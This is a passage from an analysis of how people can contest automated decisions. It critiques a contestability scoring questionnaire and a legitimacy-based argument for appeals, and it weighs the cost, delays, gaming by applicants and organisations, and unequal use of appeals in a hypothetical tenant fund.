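The model also counts for more in the score than the procedure around it. Making challenges free adds 0.007, while replacing after-the-fact explanations with a model that is explainable by design adds 0.15. No item measures whether the organisation returns money or restores someone's status after a mistake.

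Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring relies on subjective judgement. They scored their three illustrative examples themselves, and do not test whether systems with higher scores correct more errors. They give a credit-scoring example a total of 0.44, although its rows add up to 0.513. The questionnaire is still useful as a checklist, especially if an organisation treats some items as essential. For example, a system could fail outright if the people affected can't object or the reviewer can't change the result.

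A more direct measure would be the share of wrong decisions that the procedure corrects. In the audit example, it corrects 40 of about 180 wrong decisions, or 22%.

### Acceptance and accuracy

Abiri defends contestation as part of a broader proposal for making AI systems legitimate, meaning that people believe those who hold power use it rightfully. Abiri also proposes that institutions the public already recognises set the rules for these systems and publish the rules and reasons in familiar forms.

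The argument draws on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people are more willing to accept even unfavourable decisions when they have a say and receive a clear explanation from someone neutral and respectful. This is a good reason to treat the tenant politely and listen to her, but it doesn't show that listening corrects errors. Abiri, whose article presents no new data, also cites a Chinese study in which orderly legal procedure made policies, including online censorship, seem more legitimate.

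Abiri asks for real remedies to guard against "theatrical" appeals, which change nothing. Regular audits would be a further check, since they count wrong decisions whether or not the people affected are satisfied.

### Cost, delay, gaming and unequal use

An easier procedure will cost more to run. If appeals in the audit example rose from 60 to 300 a month and each took an hour, the fund would need about two full-time reviewers. An audit of 200 files at half an hour each would add 100 hours, though the fund could run one every three months. Adobe argued in the Australian consultation that internal reviews could burden small businesses, which might instead share an outside reviewer. Fixing the fault behind 108 wrong refusals a month would offset some of the cost, because the fund would no longer have to review appeals against them.

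More appeals could also lengthen waits. A research group at the University of New South Wales asked in its submission whether a flurry of objections would block decision-making and cause hardship. The fund can limit the delay by taking urgent cases first and letting staff correct simple data errors, such as a wrong date, without a full review.

People who owe money might object only to delay payment. Charging ordinary interest on debts that the reviewer upholds, with no extra penalty, would remove most of that advantage without punishing honest mistakes. Someone who has already paid under protest can't delay payment by objecting, so there is little reason to suspect her of this. Applicants might also use the fund's explanations to invent better answers, but the fund can ask for a payslip to check them. Organisations can game the procedure too, for example by recording a dispute as "resolved"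 when the person gives up.

Unequal use of appeals is harder to fix. Suppose the fund wrongly refuses 100 fluent English speakers and 100 people who speak little English. If 40 of the fluent speakers and 10 of the others appeal successfully, 60 fluent speakers and 90 people who speak little English are still wrongly refused. Translation and free advocates should narrow that gap, but some people will still not appeal. As a forum convened by the consulting firm KPMG said in the consultation, the "onus of contest shouldn't rest solely with victims".

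Audits cover people who never object, but a small audit may reveal little about a minority. If only 20 of the 200 sampled files belong to tenants who needed an interpreter, and three of those refusals were wrong, the error rate is again 15%, but the margin of error is roughly 16 points. The fund would have to sample many more of these tenants' files to find out whether it wrongly refuses them more often than others.
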